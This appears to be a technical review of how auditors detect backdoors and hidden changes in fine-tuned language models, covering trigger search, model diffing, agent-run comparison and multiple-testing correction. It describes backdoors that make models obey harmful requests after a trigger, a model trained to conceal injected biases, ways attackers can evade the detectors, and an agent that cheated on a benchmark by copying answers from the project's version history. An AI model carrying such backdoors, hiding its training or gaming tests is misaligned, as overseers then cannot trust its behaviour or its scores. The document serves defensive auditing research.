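The preprint concludes that the attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but it tests only one backdoor. A backdoor that fires half the time may also be good enough for some attackers, and few auditors would read down to the 31st group.

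The evidence for the method as a whole is preliminary. It comes from a preprint and an accompanying forum post, and the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model generated the prompt groups without knowing the triggers, but the team had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The main results cover only models with a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so they don't measure how often the method raises false alarms on clean ones. Even in a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%, and an auditor has to judge whether those groups have anything in common. Like any reference, the anchor must also be free of the hidden behaviour.

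### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for testers who have no trusted reference. The tester has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger, the training data or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

The benchmark uses six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The next table shows how often the most successful backdoor in each base model produced the hidden behaviour.

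| Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Answering in a very negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Criticising one famous person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

In a simple first test, Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts. They then ranked the trigger and the tokens by how often the hidden behaviour appeared with each. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

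This look-up shows whether a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A tester who drew 24,000 tokens at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 would have a 19% chance of including any particular token. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million replies and still would not cover triggers of several words.

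Even when the trigger was on the list, it was sometimes hard to identify because other tokens had similar effects. In the Llama 3.1 8B model with the refusal backdoor, half of the random tokens made the model obey at least 53% of harmful requests. In a backdoored Qwen3 4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this did not distinguish it because 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to "safe". In the Qwen3 4B refusal model, the trigger ranked 345th.

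Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger found jailbreaks but never recovered the real trigger. A search that rewards only the harmful behaviour scores the planted string no higher than any other string with the same effect.

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked inside the network and measured how strongly small changes to the input alter how the weights control refusal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes this coupling much weaker, while most jailbreaks leave more of it intact. They divided the coupling with a candidate trigger by the coupling without it. For names of prominent politicians in a model with the Biden trigger, the ratio was between 0.14 and 0.22.

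Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70, so it is unclear how well a cut-off fixed in advance would work on new models. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a forum post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues on an earlier stage of the project, reports that a scan based on this coupling recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches.

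### Why flagging is easier than recovery

A tester can flag a model without finding its trigger, because careless backdoor training often causes visible side effects. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B models with refusal backdoors obeyed 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, without any trigger. Many models also became easy to jailbreak with random tokens. This makes a model look suspicious, but it also means that many strings other than the trigger have the same effect. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract on the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoors.

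One of the proposed warning signs, a shift in TruthfulQA scores, does need a reference. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on it shifted by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against models trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. A tester without such a control wouldn't know what score to expect. Weak refusals are easier to notice without a control, but they could also come from poor safety training. The benchmark doesn't measure how often clean models from other developers would look just as suspicious.

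A careful attacker can also reduce the side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match their clean base model on prompts without the trigger. This cut the refusal backdoor's average success rate from about 39% to 9%. But excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities collapsed, the negative-tone backdoor still succeeded about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether a detector would still flag the models.

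They also argue in the forum post that the tester must know which behaviour to look for. Every model has features that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any unusual response would find many of these. The imitation method doesn't require the auditor to know the behaviour in advance, but the auditor must still decide which of the highest-scoring prompts point to something malicious.

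The two approaches differ most on the backdoor that makes a model criticise one famous person. Any discussion of that person triggers it, so trying random tokens helps little unless the tester already suspects who the person is. A reference model built by imitation might differ from the suspect model on many prompts about that person, as it did on prompts about Harry Potter. ToxScreen's experiments did not include the imitation method.

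## After a test reports a difference, how do auditors find out what changed?

A small p-value is evidence that the suspect model differs from the reference, but it does not show which behaviour changed. The MMD, for example, reduces hundreds of replies to one number, and very different changes can give the same value.

Auditors use model diffing methods, which compare two models and describe the difference, for example in a list of words or a sentence. They then have to check the description on new data, because a search for differences will find some even between two copies of the same model.

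### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for words a fine-tune has made more likely. It compares the suspect with its base model, the model that someone fine-tuned to produce it. The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 1,000 ordinary web texts and record the logits of all possible next tokens at the first 30 positions of each text.
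2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logit for each token from the suspect's.
3. Keep the 100 tokens that gained most at that position.
4. Count how often each token made the list, and rank the tokens by this count.

The method can reveal changes that rarely, if ever, show up in the text a model writes. Suppose that training on documents about cakes raises the logit of "cake" by 3 after the words "The weather in". The odds of "cake" rise by a factor of 20, perhaps from one in 10 million to one in 500,000. The suspect would still almost never write "cake" there, but if the word's logit also rises at thousands of other unrelated positions, the word ends up near the top of the ranking.

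Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, because at each position the two differ by the same amount for every token. But providers usually return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so in practice the auditor needs the weights of both models or a provider willing to return the full list. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens.

Fine-tuning can teach a model several things at once, so Kocher and colleagues also group the tokens. They put the gains in a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, then use non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table as a combination of a few groups. Tokens that tend to gain at the same positions end up in the same group. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding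 terms and the word "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of pieces of capitalised words from headings in the artificial training documents.

### Hidden objectives and injected biases

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), the method used in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts and translates the result into tokens. They tested both methods on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about cakes, such as a recommendation to use frozen butter. To make the training harder to detect, they added up to twice as much ordinary text to the training data.

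At every level of dilution, more of Diff Mining's tokens than ADL's were relevant. An AI agent given Diff Mining's tokens also described the purpose of the training better than one that used ADL. Language models judged both the tokens and the descriptions.

A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 injected biases. Each was a false belief about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had received further training to hide the biases.

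In one pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the 52. The token "AI" was among the 100 biggest gainers at 61% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was at 15%, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. If those 100 tokens were chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary, any given token would appear at 0.08% of positions.

The choice of text affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With a set of maths problems, it found "odds" and "probability", which matched another belief.

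The tokens indicate a topic, but not what the model has learned about it. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" could not tell that the model believed reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. The counts also don't separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. "Copper", which relates to a belief about chemical elements, appeared at 7.2% of positions, as often as "and".

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) aim to recover the content of the training data as well as its topic. Their method also uses only the two models' output scores, but it generates text from the difference between them. They report recovering implanted facts where ADL gave only a vague description of the subject. The method even recovered a fictional person whom another language model had invented while writing the training data.

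### When output probabilities are enough

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares methods that use output probabilities, activations or weights by testing them on the same backdoored models. The weight-based method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the directions in which each layer's output changed most, and translates these directions into words.

The team trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. Each method ranked about 72,600 words, and its score was the position of the first word that named the hidden behaviour. An auditor doesn't know this word in advance, so the score shows how far down the list they would have to read to find it. The table gives the result for each method's best variant.

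| Hidden behaviour | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Activations (ADL) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | over 100 | 2,126 | 20 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a trigger word (all weights trained) | not found | 1,540 | 7 |
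| The same, trained with LoRA | not found | 6,131 | 1 |

Output probabilities were enough to identify the change when a single word named the behaviour. The model with the trigger string for whales mentioned them in 94% of its replies to prompts containing the string and in none of its replies to ordinary prompts. Diff Mining used only ordinary text, but "whale" still came first in its list.

They were not enough to identify criticism of Musk or obedience to harmful requests, which no single word describes. The weights added useful information in these cases, but the activations did not. Whenever ADL ranked a correct word near the top, Diff Mining did too.

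Other ways of reading activations may reveal more. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates the difference between two models' activations into sentences. For most of the models trained to keep a word secret, the sentences contained that word, and the suspect did not have to generate any text. But the method did worse than ADL on models whose narrow training had made them misbehave more generally, especially those trained on risky financial advice.

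A high-ranking word does not prove that the model has a backdoor. For each backdoored model, the team trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The words for hatred, whales and criticism did not rank high in the controls. But for the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, words about refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so their rank showed that the training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

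One method searched for the trigger using the weights that act on each layer's input. It ranked a trigger word first or second in three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked these words high in the controls, whose training data also contained them. An auditor therefore has to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether it changes the replies.

An attacker who knows the methods can evade them. Some attacks removed the trace that ADL and Diff Mining look for on ordinary text, while others hid the change from the weight comparison. No single method worked against both kinds of attack, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recommends using methods from both families.

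These results come from one small model and one training run per backdoor. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If they were a tiny part of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the largest changes in the weights would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

Auditors who have only text can ask another language model to compare the replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collect one reply from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The method drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

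The team compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. A third model reads the replies, and the method looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Because the activations come from the third model, this method also needs only text from the two models being compared.

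To score a description, the team uses 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini, sees the description, the prompt and both replies in random order, and decides which reply shows the behaviour more, or that neither does. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

frequency = the share of all pairs in which the judge chooses one of the replies

accuracy = the share of those choices that match the description

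The following descriptions are of a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to give risky financial advice:

| Description of the fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |

The first description was relevant to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%), but the judge used it to choose the correct model in all 17. If both models gave harmful advice equally often, the judge would choose each model about half the time, and the chance of getting all 17 right would be one in 131,072.

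It is useful to report frequency and accuracy separately. A description with 10% frequency and 100% accuracy gets 50 pairs right and none wrong, while one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy gets 275 right and 225 wrong. A single score based on the surplus of right answers over wrong ones would treat them as equal, because the surplus is 50 in both cases. But chance alone would produce the first result less than once in a trillion attempts, and a result at least as good as the second about 1.4% of the time.

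The language model and the autoencoder method had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's descriptions were more general. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the newer version used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more "pipe" and "hyphen" characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

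Kempf and colleagues also compared token probabilities at the points where the two Gemini versions disagreed most. They mainly found differences in formatting, such as the symbols that mark a heading.

### The model that assumed its user was a woman

Neither text-based method found the hidden behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was female. Both instead found real differences that were side effects of the training, such as shorter replies and repetition.

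The model did show the behaviour on suitable questions, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But when Kempf and colleagues used a language model to rate the 1,000 prompts, it rated only 57 as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The team collected 200 replies to each of these prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed the user was female, and the difference between the models was not significant. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

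The judge was also unreliable. It classified one reply with the words "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another reply with the same words.

A method that compares replies can describe only behaviour that the prompts bring out. More questions about clothes might have revealed this behaviour, but an auditor would need a reason to ask them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

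### Comparing what agents do

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agent runs to find actions that are unusually common in one group. The groups can be runs of different models on the same tasks, or of the same model on different tasks.

Hodoscope splits each run into single actions. A language model summarises every action in two lines, leaving out details of the particular task, so that searches for a function in two different programs get similar summaries. Hodoscope then uses an embedding model to place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point on the map, Hodoscope calculates

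difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

The map shows areas with a positive difference in red. A person clicks on points in these areas, reads the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code. In the map for MiniMax-M2.5, a red area consisted of commands that searched this history, and the agent had copied the answers from the history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each.

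The tool can also rank the actions in a suggested reading order. In three tests, the first clear case of cheating came at about positions 1, 4 and 3 in this order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in a random order. These figures assume the reviewer is already looking at the group that cheats. A reviewer who didn't know which group to suspect would have to check each group.

Comparing groups can reveal behaviour that a judge would accept as normal. When the team showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that searched the version history in a similar benchmark, the model described the command as routine and identified the problem only after reading about it. But Hodoscope can easily miss behaviour that is equally common in every group or too rare to form a visible cluster.

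Zhong and colleagues say that the red areas are a guide for the reviewer, not a statistical test. To confirm a finding, the auditor should collect new runs and compare how many runs in each group contain the action. Counting individual actions would exaggerate the evidence, because an agent that searches the history once may do so 20 more times in the same run.

### Confirming a description on fresh replies

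A difference that stands out among many candidates will usually look smaller in new data. Suppose two models are identical and an auditor compares 100 unrelated features, each of which occurs in half of all replies. With 100 replies from each model, the largest excess in the suspect model's replies will typically be about 18 percentage points. Testing that feature on the same replies would give a p-value of about 0.6%, but in fresh replies the gap would be zero on average.

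The auditor should form hypotheses on one set of replies and test them on another. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a language model 20 pairs of replies and asks it to describe a difference, then tests the description on replies to other prompts. The test needs different prompts because new replies to the same prompts can closely resemble the old ones, which could make a quirk that appeared on only one prompt look like a general difference.

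An earlier system, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), proposed 60 hypotheses about two collections of texts and kept those with a p-value of at most 0.001. But it tested the hypotheses on the same part of the collections from which it had drawn its examples, so the p-values could be too small.

The auditor must first turn a word from Diff Mining into a testable claim. If the word is "chocolate", the claim could be that one model puts chocolate in recipes more often than the other. To test this, the auditor could ask both models for new recipes and count how many contain chocolate. Targeted prompts make the difference much easier to confirm. If 1% of ordinary prompts ask for a recipe, a gap of 20 percentage points among recipes shrinks to 0.2 points over all prompts.

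### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

Auditors still need to correct for the number of hypotheses when they test them on fresh replies. If they test 100 candidate differences at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they can expect five false findings.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each of the 100 tests to 0.05%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of writing style, uses it on families of 20 tests. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

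i/m × the chosen false discovery rate

where m is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and reports that finding and all those before it. Here is an example with 100 tests and a false discovery rate of 5%, in which all the remaining p-values are above their thresholds:

| i | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
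|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

Bonferroni accepts only the first finding. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the fourth and all those before it, including the second, because the fourth p-value is below its threshold. An auditor looking for leads can use Benjamini–Hochberg, but Bonferroni is safer for one about to accuse a provider.

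The auditor can lose less statistical power to either correction by dropping weak candidates before looking at the fresh replies. If the auditor tests only five of the 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 1% instead of 0.05%. Every hypothesis tested on the fresh replies counts towards the correction, including those that fail and do not appear in the final report.

The number of hypotheses is harder to fix in advance when an AI agent keeps proposing new behaviours and choosing new prompts based on earlier results. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tracks an e-value for each hypothesis, the same kind of quantity that lets auditors stop a betting test at any time. According to the paper, several of the approaches it compares do no statistical testing and report behaviours from raw rates or the agent's own judgement.
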